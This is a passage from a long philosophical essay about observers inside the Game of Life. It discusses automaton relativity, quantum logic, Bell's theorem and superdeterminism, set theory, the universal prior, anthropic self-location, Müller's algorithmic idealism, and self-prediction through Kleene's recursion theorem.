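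This is less of an achievement than it may seem. Svozil distinguishes conventions about clocks from physical facts, and notes that the laws of his automaton need not look the same to observers moving at different velocities. The tilt comes from the clock convention, but the factor √(1 − *v*²) makes sense only if moving clocks and rulers behave in the right way.

The inhabitants can always choose relativity's coordinates, but its laws will hold only if the rule makes moving objects shrink. Suppose a clock counts a ray's round trips between two mirrors that always stay 8 cells apart. Each round trip takes 16 ticks if the clock is at rest and 18 if it moves at a third of a cell per tick. Two observers with such clocks, one at rest and one moving away at that speed, each send a ray after every round trip. Both receive a ray every 24 ticks, which is 1.5 round trips on the resting clock but only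 1.33 on the moving one. The observers can compare these figures and work out who is moving. In relativity, both figures would be about 1.41. That would require the moving mirrors to be 7.54 cells apart, which a grid of whole cells can only approximate.

The choice of signal also matters. Svozil borrows John Casti's example of creatures that perceive only sound and regard its speed as an absolute limit. Suppose observers in the automaton synchronise their clocks with a signal that moves one cell every four ticks, while they move one cell every five. Something that travels at half a cell per tick will then seem to them to arrive before it set out. Svozil attributes this kind of apparent time travel to how the observers set their clocks. An observer in Life that used gliders as its signal could see the same effect, because the fastest spaceships travel along a row at half a cell per tick.

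### When one measurement rules out another

Observers inside an automaton may also find that some measurements exclude one another, as in quantum mechanics. In the three-button machine described earlier, each button tests whether the machine was in one particular state, but pressing it erases the evidence needed for the other tests.

*Computational universes*, also by Svozil, works out the logic of what an experimenter can test on this machine. Button 1 tests "it was in state 1" and "it was in state 2 or 3", and the other buttons test the corresponding pairs. With "always true" and "never true", that makes eight propositions. In this logic, one proposition implies another only if a single button tests both.

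A familiar law of logic then fails. Normally "*a* and (*b* or *c*)" means the same as "(*a* and *b*) or (*a* and *c*)". Let *a* be "state 1", *b* "state 2" and *c* "not state 2":

- "*b* or *c*" is always true, so the whole of the first expression amounts to *a*.
- "*a* and *b*" is never true.
- "*a* and *c*" would have to be a proposition that implies both "state 1" and "not state 2". No button tests these two together, so only "never true" qualifies.

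The second expression is therefore never true, although the first sometimes is. Propositions about an electron's spin along three different directions have the same structure.

Someone outside the machine would object that state 1 obviously isn't state 2, and could keep using ordinary logic. An observer who had worked out the machine's design could do the same. The unusual logic comes from counting only what a single experiment can test, which is sensible for someone who doesn't know what is inside.

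An observer with many identical machines could press a different button on each, but quantum mechanics doesn't allow anyone to copy a photon in an unknown state. *Computational universes* also acknowledges that no finite automaton can reproduce either the logic of spin in every possible direction or contextuality. Contextuality means that we can't explain all quantum measurements by values that existed beforehand and didn't depend on what else we measured. An automaton can therefore reproduce one puzzling feature of quantum mechanics without explaining the rest.

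### 't Hooft's automaton and Bell's theorem

According to Science News, the physicist and Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft thinks that information processing on a submicroscopic scale produces the quantum features of the world. He calls this the cellular automaton interpretation. On this view, the world is always in one definite state, and quantum states are part of how people inside it describe it.

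A machine that cycles through three states shows how one can describe a deterministic system in quantum terms. Write the states as **e**₁, **e**₂ and **e**₃, and let *U* be the operation of one tick:

*U***e**₁ = **e**₂,  *U***e**₂ = **e**₃,  *U***e**₃ = **e**₁

Quantum mechanics also allows sums of states, called superpositions. Let *ω* be a complex number other than 1 whose cube is 1. Then *U* multiplies the superposition **e**₁ + *ω***e**₂ + *ω*²**e**₃ by *ω*². In quantum mechanics, a state that changes only in this way has a definite energy. The machine is never in such a state, but the superposition is convenient for calculating what the cycle does. Life doesn't fit this description as it stands, because its rule often turns two different states into the same one, which quantum operations of this kind never do.

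Bell's theorem is the main obstacle to 't Hooft's proposal. Suppose a source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, who are far apart. Each chooses one of three settings on their own detector, which then shows red or green. Whenever they choose the same setting, they get the same colour.

If no influence can pass between the particles in time, the obvious explanation is that both carry the same instructions, such as "red for settings 1 and 2, green for 3". Suppose Alice and Bob choose different settings. These instructions give them the same colour for settings 1 and 2, but not for 1 and 3 or 2 and 3. Any other instructions also give the same colour for at least one of the three pairs. So if the choices are random and independent of the instructions, the colours will match at least a third of the time. For suitable particles and detectors, quantum mechanics predicts a quarter, and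 experiments support quantum mechanics.

On a Life board, nothing travels faster than one cell per tick, so patterns sent to two distant detectors would have to carry their instructions. This seems to mean that observers there could never find the quantum result.

't Hooft replies that the choices were never independent. *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) explains that, in his interpretation, the initial state of the universe determines everything, including what Alice and Bob choose to measure. Physicists call such theories superdeterministic. With the instructions above, Alice and Bob would only need to choose settings 1 and 2 in a quarter of the cases where their settings differ, instead of a third.

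This reply requires more than determinism. Suppose one region of a Life board's initial state determines Alice's and Bob's settings, and a separate region determines the instructions. If independent coin tosses decided whether each cell started live or dead, the settings would be statistically independent of the instructions, even though the rule fixes both. 't Hooft needs an initial state in which such regions are correlated in the right way. The correlation would also have to survive whatever method Alice and Bob used to choose their settings, whether they tossed coins or looked up digits of π.

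*The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) defines superdeterminism as giving up both the assumption that there are no "conspiracies" of this kind and the statistical independence of the settings from the hidden facts about the particles. On this definition, giving up independence is not enough, because theories in which later measurements influence earlier events also give it up. According to *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), most physicists reject superdeterminism because we can't trust any experiment if we can't choose what to measure independently of what we are measuring. According to *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics*, superdeterminism also makes it doubtful whether Alice and Bob are making choices at all.

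The objection about trust may be too broad, since a superdeterminist could claim that the correlations matter only in quantum experiments. But the superdeterminist would then need to explain why they appear only there. Without such an explanation, 't Hooft's reply shows that a deterministic, local automaton could produce quantum results, but gives us no reason to expect one to.

Bell's argument also assumes that places far apart for the observers are also far apart on the board. A computer in Life could simulate a small quantum system, including two laboratories far apart in the simulation. It could work out both laboratories' results together, using pseudorandom numbers to choose them. Simulated observers would then find quantum correlations with no conspiracy in the initial state, because cells that represent distant places could exchange signals freely. The simulation would probably be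 extremely slow, since the known general methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles.

### Physics that ends and mathematics that doesn't

All these observers use their mathematics to describe, at least approximately, something that happens on the board. McCarthy pointed to mathematics that goes beyond such descriptions in the 2004 note described earlier, where he observed that physicists in Life could finish their physics but not their mathematics.

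Gödel's work explains why mathematics has no end in this sense. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. The observer can add "Peano arithmetic is consistent" as a new axiom, but the longer list of axioms can't prove its own consistency either, and the same is true however many axioms the observer adds this way.

However, physics and mathematics are less clearly separated than McCarthy's note suggests. For any such list of axioms, there is a Life pattern that searches for a contradiction and sends out a glider if it finds one. Saying that the axioms are consistent then amounts to predicting that the glider will never appear. Knowing the rule completes the observer's physics if physics means only the fundamental law, but physics that includes everything the law implies is inexhaustible, as mathematics is.

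Even theorems about enormous infinite sets can have consequences for finite patterns. Mathematicians have proposed axioms, stronger than the standard ones for set theory, which state that certain very large sets exist. Some of these imply that the standard axioms are consistent, and therefore that the pattern searching them for a contradiction will never send out its glider. The standard axioms alone can't prove this.

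Other parts of set theory have no such consequences. The clearest example is the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If the standard axioms are consistent, they neither prove nor refute it. Adding the hypothesis or its negation to those axioms doesn't let the observer prove anything new about what any finite pattern will do.

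### The transfinite objection

A commenter on *A Philosophical Tautology* used such mathematics to challenge the author's view. The commenter imagined that the AI on the Life board discovers transfinite mathematics (the theory of different sizes of infinity) or continuum mechanics. The rule and the initial state determine this discovery, but neither theory can apply to a Life universe. The commenter concluded that the author must either call such mathematics false because it isn't physical, which the commenter called finitism, or accept that both platonism and physicalism are wrong.

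The commenter dismissed continuum mechanics too quickly. A computer built in Life can run a lattice gas, and continuum mechanics would describe the simulated flow well at large scales. The objection is stronger for transfinite mathematics, because nothing on the board comes in uncountable numbers.

One can reply that the set of possible initial boards is uncountable. Given any numbered list of initial states, we can number the cells and build a new state by making cell 1 the opposite of what it is in state 1, cell 2 the opposite of what it is in state 2, and so on. The new state differs from every state on the list, so no list can be complete. The mathematics of uncountable sets therefore describes the range of worlds that the rule allows, even if it describes nothing in any one of them.

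A finitist can accept the construction without believing in an uncountable set, by treating it as a recipe that takes any list of states and produces one the list leaves out. Some finitists, called ultrafinitists, reject much more. Quanta Magazine's *What Can We Gain by Losing Infinity?* profiles Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician who rejects infinity altogether and doubts that numbers too large for anyone to write out are numbers at all. Edward Nelson, who tried to rebuild arithmetic without infinity, found that he could not even prove from his axioms that *a* + *b* always equals *b* + *a*. Mathematicians have not yet agreed on axioms that exclude infinity and are still strong enough for useful mathematics.

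Ultrafinitists often appeal to the possibility that our universe is finite. The physicist Sean Carroll, who is sympathetic to them, told Quanta that ultrafinitism would be hard to hold if the physical world contained infinities. A Life observer's world does contain them, since the grid has no edge and the ticks never stop. The observer can't confirm this by looking, but if it correctly guesses that its world is Life, it can't use physics to argue against there being infinitely many whole numbers, though it could still use physics to argue against larger infinities.

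Formalists don't have to make the commenter's choice, because they deny that the theorems must be true of any objects. In the debate with Hut and colleagues, Tegmark similarly defined mathematics as the study of formal systems. On this view, the AI has discovered that certain conclusions follow from certain axioms, which doesn't require any infinite set to exist. The commenter also mentioned formalism as a reason why rejecting platonism doesn't establish physicalism.

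The author of *A Philosophical Tautology* gave a similar answer elsewhere in the discussion. Another participant had said that we can "intend transfinite models", that is, mean really infinite sets by what we write. The author replied that set theory's axiom of infinity needs only the symbols for "is an element of", "and", "not" and "for all". Writing ∃ ("there is") and → ("if … then") as abbreviations for combinations of these, it reads:

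∃*x* [ ∅ ∈ *x* ∧ ∀*y* ( *y* ∈ *x* → *y* ∪ {*y*} ∈ *x* ) ]

In words, some set contains the empty set and, for each of its members *y*, also contains the set obtained by adding *y* to *y*'s members. The symbols for the empty set and for adding a member are also abbreviations. The formula is short, and a finite machine can follow the rules for using it. The author concluded that everything we know about infinity can be written down in this way.

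The author's answer accounts for what the AI writes and why it writes it. Whether the symbols mean more than that is harder to settle, because a Life board could satisfy all the axioms of set theory without containing anything uncountable. If the axioms are consistent, a theorem by Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem implies that they are true of some collection whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with some relation between them playing the part of "is an element of". We can lay this relation out in one quarter of a Life board:

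1. Mark out an endless array of 2-by-2 squares, with two empty rows or columns between neighbours.
2. Put a block in row *i* and column *j* if item *i* is an "element" of item *j*, and leave the square empty if it isn't.

The blocks are far enough apart to stay unchanged forever. If we read each column as a set, every axiom holds, and so does the theorem that uncountable sets exist. Someone outside could number the blocks in any column, but a column counts as uncountable if no column in the array represents such a numbering. No program could generate this array, so Tegmark's restriction to computable structures would exclude the board. But the board is a possible initial state of Life, and three quarters of it would be free for an observer.

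A platonist will say that this array is not what the observer means by "set", because the observer means to include *every* collection of whole numbers and the array leaves most of them out. If such collections exist outside the board, the theorems can be about them, just as set theorists could continue their work unchanged if our universe turned out to be finite. But the observer's intention is itself a pattern of cells, and that pattern would be the same whether "set" referred to the array or to the collections outside the board.

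The platonist can reply that the author faces the same difficulty. A proof has to be finite, but the axioms of arithmetic also allow unintended interpretations, in which some "numbers" come after all the ordinary ones. So the author too must explain how a pattern of cells can mean exactly the ordinary finite numbers. On a Life board, the author can answer that a proof is finite if a machine finishes writing it at some tick, but there is no similar standard on the board for "every collection of whole numbers".

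## Does a mathematical universe change what the observer should expect?

The argument in *A Philosophical Tautology* leaves open the possibility that a mathematical universe explains the rule and the initial state. If the board sits inside a model of set theory, the model determines the board's rule and initial state. The post's author replied that mathematics is compatible with every consistent rule and every initial state, so knowing about the model would not help the AI predict either. The AI could say that a mathematical universe explains why its rule is consistent, but it would then have to explain why the mathematical universe is consistent.

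This is a good reply to the bare claim that all mathematical structures exist, but not to someone who adds that simple structures count for more than complicated ones. That person should expect to find a simple rule, and finding a needlessly complicated one would be evidence against their view.

Anyone who believes in infinitely many structures needs unequal weights anyway, because nobody can draw from an infinite list with equal chances. Suppose you could draw two positive whole numbers this way. Whatever the first number is, only finitely many numbers are smaller, so the second is certain to be larger. But if you look at the second number first, the same reasoning makes the first certain to be larger. Scott Alexander quotes this paradox in *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*. He solves it by listing the universes from simplest to most complex and giving them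 weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1.

One reader complained that belief in all possible universes would have stopped science. People in 1650 could have said that the Earth's orbit is just one of the mathematical possibilities, and never looked for Newton's law of gravity. Alexander answers that the weighting favours a single law covering both orbits and tides over a separate equation for each, so scientists still have a reason to look for deeper laws.

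### The universal prior

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a precise way to weight possibilities by simplicity. Imagine a universal computer that reads input bits one at a time and prints output bits that it can't erase. Someone chooses each input bit by tossing a fair coin. The universal prior of a string *x* is the probability that the output begins with *x*:

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|), summed over every program *p* that makes the computer print *x*

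Here |*p*| is the length of the program in bits, and a program counts only if the computer has read exactly *p* when it prints the last bit of *x*. If only two programs count, one 5 bits long and the other 7, M(*x*) is 1/32 + 1/128 = 5/128. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so short programs dominate the sum.

In Solomonoff induction, an observer that has recorded *x* predicts the next bit by comparing M(*x*0) with M(*x*1). After *n* ones in a row, for example, the probability of a zero is usually about 1/*n*. If any computable process, even a partly random one, generates the data, the method's predictions will almost certainly converge to the process's own probabilities. But no program can calculate M exactly, because no general method can tell which programs will eventually print *x*. An observer on a Life board could only approximate it.

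The prior also depends on the computer, or equivalently on the programming language. In the 18-bit table described earlier, Life and HighLife are equally simple. But hobbyists list the numbers of live neighbours that lead to birth and survival, writing Life as B3/S23 and HighLife as B36/S23, which makes Life one digit shorter. A third language could make HighLife the shortest by calling it "H" and spelling out every other rule.

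Alexander imagines a language in which the single bit 1 stands for the entire Harry Potter universe, which would then be the simplest universe of all. We can't reject this language on the grounds that its compiler is very complicated, because we would have to measure the compiler in some language too, and a mathematical universe that runs on no hardware gives us no reason to choose one. *A Philosophical Tautology* raised the same doubt about measuring simplicity by the shortest description.

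If a program of *c* bits can translate one language into another, switching languages changes any probability by a factor of at most about 2*ᶜ*. This factor doesn't grow as data come in, so a long enough record outweighs it. But a 100-bit translator allows a factor of about 10³⁰, so an observer that hasn't seen any data yet has no definite answer about what kind of world to expect.

### One world or all of them

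Suppose two observers each give Life a weight of 2/3 and HighLife a weight of 1/3. One believes that only one of these worlds exists and is unsure which. The other believes that both exist and that it is twice as likely to be in the Life world. Each is about to surround a dead cell with six live neighbours, which would bring the cell to life only under HighLife. Both expect the cell to come to life with probability 1/3. If it stays dead, both conclude that they are in the Life world.

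The same holds for any list of worlds. Let *wᵢ* be the weight of world *i*, and let P*ᵢ* be the probability that this world gives to a record. The forecast for the next observation *b*, given the record *x*, is:

P(*b* | *x*) = Σ *wᵢ* P*ᵢ*(*x* followed by *b*) / Σ *wᵢ* P*ᵢ*(*x*)

For the first observer, *wᵢ* is its degree of belief that world *i* is the only one. For the second, *wᵢ* measures how much world *i* counts in a collection of worlds that all exist. Both observers do the same calculation, so whether the other worlds exist makes no difference to the forecast. The physicist Markus Müller similarly notes in *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017) that one can read the universal prior as a mixture of all computable worlds, but that using it doesn't commit anyone to a multiverse.

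The weighting therefore does lead to predictions, but someone who believes in a single world can use the same weights as degrees of belief, which are a familiar idea. The second observer must also explain what it means for one existing world to count twice as much as another, which is unclear.

### When the number of observers matters

The two views seem to disagree when worlds contain different numbers of observers. Suppose there are only two candidate rules. One takes 20 bits to describe, and its board has one observer. The other takes 30 bits, and its board has 2¹⁵ (32,768) observers. All the observers have seen the same things so far. Which rule should one of them expect to live under?

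| Method | Weight of the 20-bit rule | Weight of the 30-bit rule | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity alone | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻³⁰ | 1,024 to 1 for the 20-bit rule |
| Simplicity times number of observers | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻³⁰ × 2¹⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵ | 32 to 1 for the 30-bit rule |

Someone who thinks both boards exist may find the second method natural, because the observer is one of 32,769 and nearly all of them live under the 30-bit rule. The first method may appeal more to someone who thinks only one board exists, because the number of neighbours an observer would have seems irrelevant to which board is real. Believing in the mathematical universe therefore seems to shift the odds by a factor of 32,768.

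But either believer can use either method. A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, whom Alexander quotes, holds that you are more likely to exist if more people exist, which philosophers call the self-indication assumption. An observer that accepts this assumption but believes in only one board must multiply each rule's probability by the number of observers it would produce, which again gives 32 to 1 for the 30-bit rule. Someone who believes in both boards can instead divide each board's weight equally among its observers. Each observer under the 30-bit rule gets 2⁻⁴⁵, and together they get 2⁻³⁰, so the odds return to 1,024 to 1 for the 20-bit rule. The shift in the odds comes from the principle an observer uses to locate itself, not from how many boards exist.

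Both principles have awkward consequences. Suppose the observer learns that it was the first on its board. If it had multiplied the weight by the number of observers, the odds become 1,024 to 1 in favor of the 20-bit rule, which seems sensible because each board has exactly one first observer. If it had divided the weight among the observers, the odds become 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻⁴⁵, or about 34 million to 1. The observer would then be almost certain that no one else will ever live on its board, mainly because it came early.

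Multiplying each description's weight by its number of observers causes a problem when populations are large. Adding "and make 10¹⁰⁰ separate copies of this" to a description may lengthen it by only a few dozen bits, but it produces 10¹⁰⁰ times as many observers. Longer descriptions can name far larger numbers. The populations grow so much faster than the weights shrink that the total is infinite, so the odds are undefined.

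The universal prior roughly divides a rule's weight among its observers. A program that prints one observer's record has to specify the observer's place as well as the rule. Specifying one of 2¹⁵ places takes about 15 bits, which cancels the advantage of having 2¹⁵ observers. The cancellation isn't exact, because some places are easier to describe than others.

### Boards with infinitely many observers

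Life's grid has no edge, so a single board could have infinitely many observers, and counting them may not tell an observer what to expect. This is a case of what cosmologists call the measure problem. Bentham's Bulldog illustrates it with an endless row of galaxies, each containing 10 billion people with true beliefs about their surroundings and one who is deceived. The deceived seem rare, but if those from the first 100 trillion galaxies moved into the first galaxy, those from the next 100 trillion into the second, and so on, every galaxy would have far more deceived people than undeceived ones, even though nobody had been added or removed. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that on Tegmark's view we have no reason to trust induction, since there are as many worlds that turn to jelly a second from now as worlds that don't.

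Alexander replies that if infinity made all such comparisons even, you would have a 50 per cent chance of being the richest person in your world, and the same chance of being the tallest, the ugliest and so on. The chance of holding none of ten such titles would be about one in a thousand, yet nearly everyone holds none. So we must already be using some unequal weighting, and we need one for any infinite universe, whether or not all mathematical structures exist. The argument does not establish which weighting is right.

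On a single Life board, cells have fixed positions, so a natural method is to count observers in larger and larger squares and see whether the proportions of different kinds approach fixed values. On a board that starts at random, they do. But this method needs a grid, so it can't compare Life with a world whose space has a different structure.

### Observers that arise by chance

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each cell of an infinite board starts live or dead. Every finite pattern then occurs somewhere at tick zero, including complete observers that remember a past that never happened. Most would fall apart almost at once. Cosmologists call the equivalent in our universe Boltzmann brains, which form through random fluctuations. Dennett cited 10¹³ cells as the size of a self-reproducing machine. If a Life observer needs that many cells in exactly the right state, the chance of finding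 one at a given position is 1 in a number with about three trillion digits.

Whether ordinary observers in Life outnumber observers with false memories depends on whether McCarthy's shield is possible. A false record of *t* quiet ticks needs about *t* extra cells to be right by chance. A true record may need far more if the observer can't protect itself. Anything within *t* cells could reach the observer in time, so a region of roughly 4*t*² cells has to start empty to guarantee quiet. For 1,000 ticks, that is 4 million cells instead of 1,000, so false memories would be more common. But if a pattern of fixed size can clear away debris and go on to produce observers, the number of cells that must be right by chance doesn't grow with *t*. Ordinary observers are then more common once their memories are long enough. Conway's guess that life would evolve on a large random board assumes that something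 like this is possible.

Nevin Climenhaga raises the same problem for Tegmark's hypothesis. He expects most observers to be chance observers, because few possible universes suit ordinary life and chance observers could appear in the rest. Alexander answers with an unsourced estimate of one Boltzmann brain every 10⁵⁰⁰ years. At that rate, it would take around 10⁵⁰⁰ universes as old as ours to produce as many Boltzmann brains as there are ordinary observers in one inhabited universe. If one universe in 10²²⁹ suits life, ordinary observers still far outnumber Boltzmann brains. Alexander admits that both numbers are "extremely made up". The calculation also leaves out the possibly endless period after the stars have gone, when only chance observers would appear.

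*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues instead that counting is the wrong approach, because the problem would arise even in a universe with no Boltzmann brains. Suppose an observer on a Life board treats every arrangement of the cells outside itself as equally likely. Its memories are then no evidence about its surroundings, and since most arrangements are disordered, it should expect chaos at the next tick. The problem arises because the observer has no preference for orderly explanations. An observer that starts from the universal prior has that preference, so it makes ordinary predictions even if it knows its universe is full of chance observers.

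This diagnosis explains why the observer needs a bias towards order. It doesn't refute someone who insists on counting, who can say that an observer that knows how many copies of itself exist should use that knowledge, so the disagreement is again about self-location.

In the discussion of *A Philosophical Tautology*, the commenter who thought a random board would have no lasting minds concluded that the initial state must be special, and that some universe-wide rule must govern how it was set up. The universal prior makes this more precise. Adding a seed to an empty grid takes *n* bits if the seed takes *n* bits to describe. A random board already contains copies of an *n*-cell seed, but the nearest is typically at one of about 2*ⁿ* positions, so specifying which one also takes about *n* bits. Locating an observer that arose by chance therefore takes about as many bits as listing it cell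 by cell, while an ordinary observer can take far fewer if it grew from a small seed.

### Why don't we live in Life?

If simple rules get most of the weight, it is surprising that we don't live in the Game of Life or a similar world. Life's rule takes 18 bits and can support any computation. The known laws of physics are much longer, and the fundamental ones, unlike Life's rule, are reversible, treat all directions alike and are quantum-mechanical. For illustration, if our laws took 1,000 bits, simplicity alone would favour Life by 2⁹⁸² to 1.

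We may live in Life, inside a pattern that simulates our physics. But the initial state would then have to include a program for our physics, making the whole description longer than that of our physics alone, so the simulation gives Life no advantage as a hypothesis.

A better answer is that a full description must include the initial state and the observer's place as well as the rule. On the figures above, our universe is more likely if these two take at least 982 bits more in Life than they do here. That is a small difference, since an arbitrary pattern of 32 by 32 cells takes 1,024 bits. Nobody knows how small a starting pattern in Life could give rise to living things. Our physical laws may also make it easier for life to start, because they conserve energy and never destroy information, whereas Life's rule quickly turns most random boards into inert debris.

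The choice of language could also change the answer. For example, one can define the universal prior with a computer built in Life. The simplest worlds would then be those that this computer could generate from short programs, and they need not contain anything that looks like a cell.

The question is therefore open, but answering it could test the simplicity weighting. If someone showed that observers arise easily on Life boards with very short descriptions, the fact that we are not among them would count against the weighting. The bare claim that all structures exist can't be tested this way, because it is compatible with our living anywhere.

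### Müller's observers without a world

These arguments all start with worlds and ask where an observer might be. Markus Müller starts with the observer. Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, makes three assumptions:

1. At each moment, an observer is in a state that a finite string of bits describes. The string covers everything the observer senses and remembers.
2. The next state adds one bit. The universal prior gives the chance that this bit is 0 or 1, after a correction that makes the two chances add up to 1.
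3. Only predictions that hold for every choice of universal computer count.

Müller intends the chances to be objective, not degrees of belief. In his example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table will probably experience falling, even if it is too stupid to expect anything. The assumptions do not include a board, a rule or a physical world.

The main theorem concerns any computable law μ that assigns probabilities to the next bit. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program for μ. Then, with a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)), the following holds for each possible next bit *b*:

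P(*b* | *x*₁…*xₙ*) − μ(*b* | *x*₁…*xₙ*) → 0 as *n* → ∞

In words, the observer's chances become indistinguishable from those of a world that obeys μ. The proof is short:

- If μ really generated the bits, Solomonoff induction would converge to μ with probability 1. Call the set of infinite sequences on which this happens *S*. So μ gives *S* a probability of 1.
- One way for the universal computer to produce bits is to run the program for μ. The universal prior therefore gives any string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it.
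- The same applies to *S*, so the universal prior gives *S* a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)).

Solomonoff proved that a good reasoner in a lawful world will eventually predict well. Müller argues in the opposite direction that if chances follow the reasoner's predictions, some observers will find themselves in what looks like a lawful world.

When this happens, a program generates the observer's experiences, using random bits where the law is probabilistic. The program's working memory contains information that the observer hasn't seen but that will affect what it sees later, much as a glider approaching a sensor will affect the sensor's reading. So it makes sense for the observer to treat the computation as an external world. The observer won't necessarily see anything that looks like a computer, because many different machines could run the same computation.

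Müller adds that a computation with a short program starts in a simple state and becomes more complex. An observer that traces its world back should therefore find a simple beginning, which he compares to the Big Bang. This is suggestive, but a simple program could start in a simple state and still give Life a random initial board, by tossing a coin for every cell before tick zero.

A second theorem deals with other observers. Suppose Alice sees Bob in her world. Her world's law gives probabilities for what his brain will register next, while the universal prior gives probabilities for what he will actually experience. These probabilities converge as Bob's record grows, provided that he never dies or forgets anything. Before that, they may differ. When they do, Müller calls the Bob whom Alice sees a "probabilistic zombie", a term that would probably apply to a Life pattern with a ten-bit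 memory.

Müller applies this idea to Boltzmann brains. Suppose a universe contains one Bob on a planet and 10⁹⁰ chance copies in exactly the same state, each about to experience something bizarre. If Bob simply counted copies, he would expect the bizarre experience. For Müller, Bob is the state that all the copies share, so it makes no sense to ask which of them he is. He should instead expect the continuation that the universal prior favours. A program that finds a chance copy must either search at random, and so hardly ever produce Bob's particular memories, or contain a full description of them. Either way the program gets very little weight, so Bob should expect an ordinary next moment however many copies there are.

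The main theorem guarantees only about a one-in-a-million probability that the observer's chances converge to a given law with a 20-bit program. Müller doesn't know whether the chances converge to some computable law with probability 1, so the theorem doesn't show that an observer will probably see a lawful world. It also doesn't establish how long convergence takes, which depends on the choice of computer. By the third assumption, the odds of 1,024 to 1 for the 20-bit rule aren't a prediction of the theory, because another universal computer could make the 30-bit rule shorter.

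Another limit is that the observer's record can only grow. An observer confined to a fixed, finite region of a Life board must eventually overwrite its memories, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. Müller's observers also can't die. If a meteorite destroys the Bob whom Alice sees, the theory still gives Bob a next bit. Müller regards the lack of forgetting as a defect and expects a better theory to change what happens to Bob.

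The theory also can't justify induction to a sceptic, because it assumes that chances follow the predictions of an ideal inductive reasoner. Instead of assuming that there is a simple, lawful world, it assumes that induction works everywhere. Müller considers this the weaker assumption, and science relies on induction anyway.

In *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), Müller generalized the theory. The new framework allows other kinds of observer state and other universal methods of induction, and the original theory becomes a preliminary example called the bit model. He hopes to find a version that allows forgetting. In one possible version, an observer would seem to live in a simple world until it lost most of its memory, and would later find itself in another. He has not yet proved that the main results carry over.

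Another article on the view, *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), has since been revised. The revision acknowledges that the original sometimes treated proposed solutions as established results, and it describes the view as an active research programme. *Realism about the external world* (2026) contrasts the view with physicalism and says that the two will usually make the same predictions for human observers. They may differ on whether a dying person whose brain is scanned will wake up in a computer simulation. Nobody outside the simulation could check, because the simulated person would claim to have woken up in either case.

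## What an agent needs mathematics for when it reasons about itself

Even an agent that knows the rule and the initial state of its board has to reason about abstract things. The Life computer in McCarthy's 1975 note knows both. It stores a list of every cell that starts live, except those in the strip that holds the list. It can work out from the list which cells in the strip start live, because it knows the code in which the list is written. It can then simulate its world from tick zero and answer any question about a given tick, though too slowly to predict its own future.

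McCarthy then imagined several of these computers on one board, with goals that require them to communicate, cooperate and compete. Each could in principle calculate from the initial state what the others will do, but he thought they would still have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to one another, and form theories about how beliefs arise and affect action. It might be hard to find out how those beliefs correspond to live and dead cells, and knowing this might be of no use to the computers.

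### How a program can contain its own description

A complete description of a machine seems to need a description of the description, and so on without end. McCarthy's strip avoids this by using the same data twice, once as a list of other cells and once as something to encode. Programmers use the same trick. This program in the language Python prints the number of characters in its own text, which is 50:

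```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program, with a gap marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, which reproduces the program exactly. The second line then counts the characters.

Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this always works. Let *P* be any program that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some data *x*. Kleene's recursion theorem states that there is a program *e* that does to its own text whatever *P* does to the text it receives:

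*e*(*x*) = *P*(*e*, *x*) for every *x*

The proof constructs *e*:

- For any program text *q*, let *D*(*q*) be the program that takes *x* and runs *q* with *q*'s own text as the first input and *x* as the second.
- Let *q* be the program that takes a text *y* and data *x*, works out *D*(*y*), and runs *P* on *D*(*y*) and *x*.
- Let *e* be *D*(*q*). Then *e*(*x*) = *q*(*q*, *x*) = *P*(*D*(*q*), *x*) = *P*(*e*, *x*).

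Since Life can run any program, an agent made of cells can have a complete and correct description of its own program.

### Why an agent can't always foresee its choice

McCarthy's computer can't predict its own future because it needs many ticks to simulate one tick of its own cells. Even a faster method would face another limit, which doesn't depend on speed.

Suppose an agent will fire a glider either left or right at tick 1,000,000. Let *F* be any program that reads an agent's text and predicts "left" or "right" before then. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is an agent that runs *F* on its own text and does the opposite of what *F* predicts. So every such program is wrong about at least one agent.

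An agent can have a good reason to do the opposite of its own latest forecast, such as a prize for doing so. If it always forecasts its choice correctly, it never wins the prize, even though it knows how to. So an agent that takes every prize it knows how to get can't always foresee its own choice. Wolpert's theorem that a device can't infer its own conclusion has the same structure.

The argument doesn't show that the choice is undetermined. Someone outside the board could predict the choice perfectly by running a copy of the agent, as long as the agent didn't learn the prediction. An agent can also foresee many of its own choices, for instance when it decides to fire left and sticks to that decision.

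Prokopenko, Davies and colleagues (2024) conjecture in *Biological arrow of time* that organisms that encode patterns about themselves run into conflicts between what their code can express and what their environment makes possible. They propose that major transitions in evolution resolve these conflicts by creating new ways to encode information. The contrary-action argument doesn't depend on this biological hypothesis.

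While deciding, the agent has to ask what would happen if it fired left and what would happen if it fired right, although the rule and the initial state allow only one of these. A commenter on *A Philosophical Tautology* argued that because decision-making constantly involves situations that never occur, reasoning about unreal worlds must be able to reach meaningful conclusions. The commenter thought that nothing would change if our own world were unreal in the same sense, and that calling it real mainly means we care about it more than about other worlds.

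The author objected that it would then be as reasonable to expect a pink elephant to appear as to expect anything else, because some possible worlds contain one. The commenter answered that reasoning starts from a particular description, and that elephants in other worlds don't affect what follows from it. This answer explains how an agent can reason about an option it won't take, but not why the agent should start from one description of its surroundings rather than another. The author's appeal to past observations is needed to explain that choice.

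### Uncertainty about what follows

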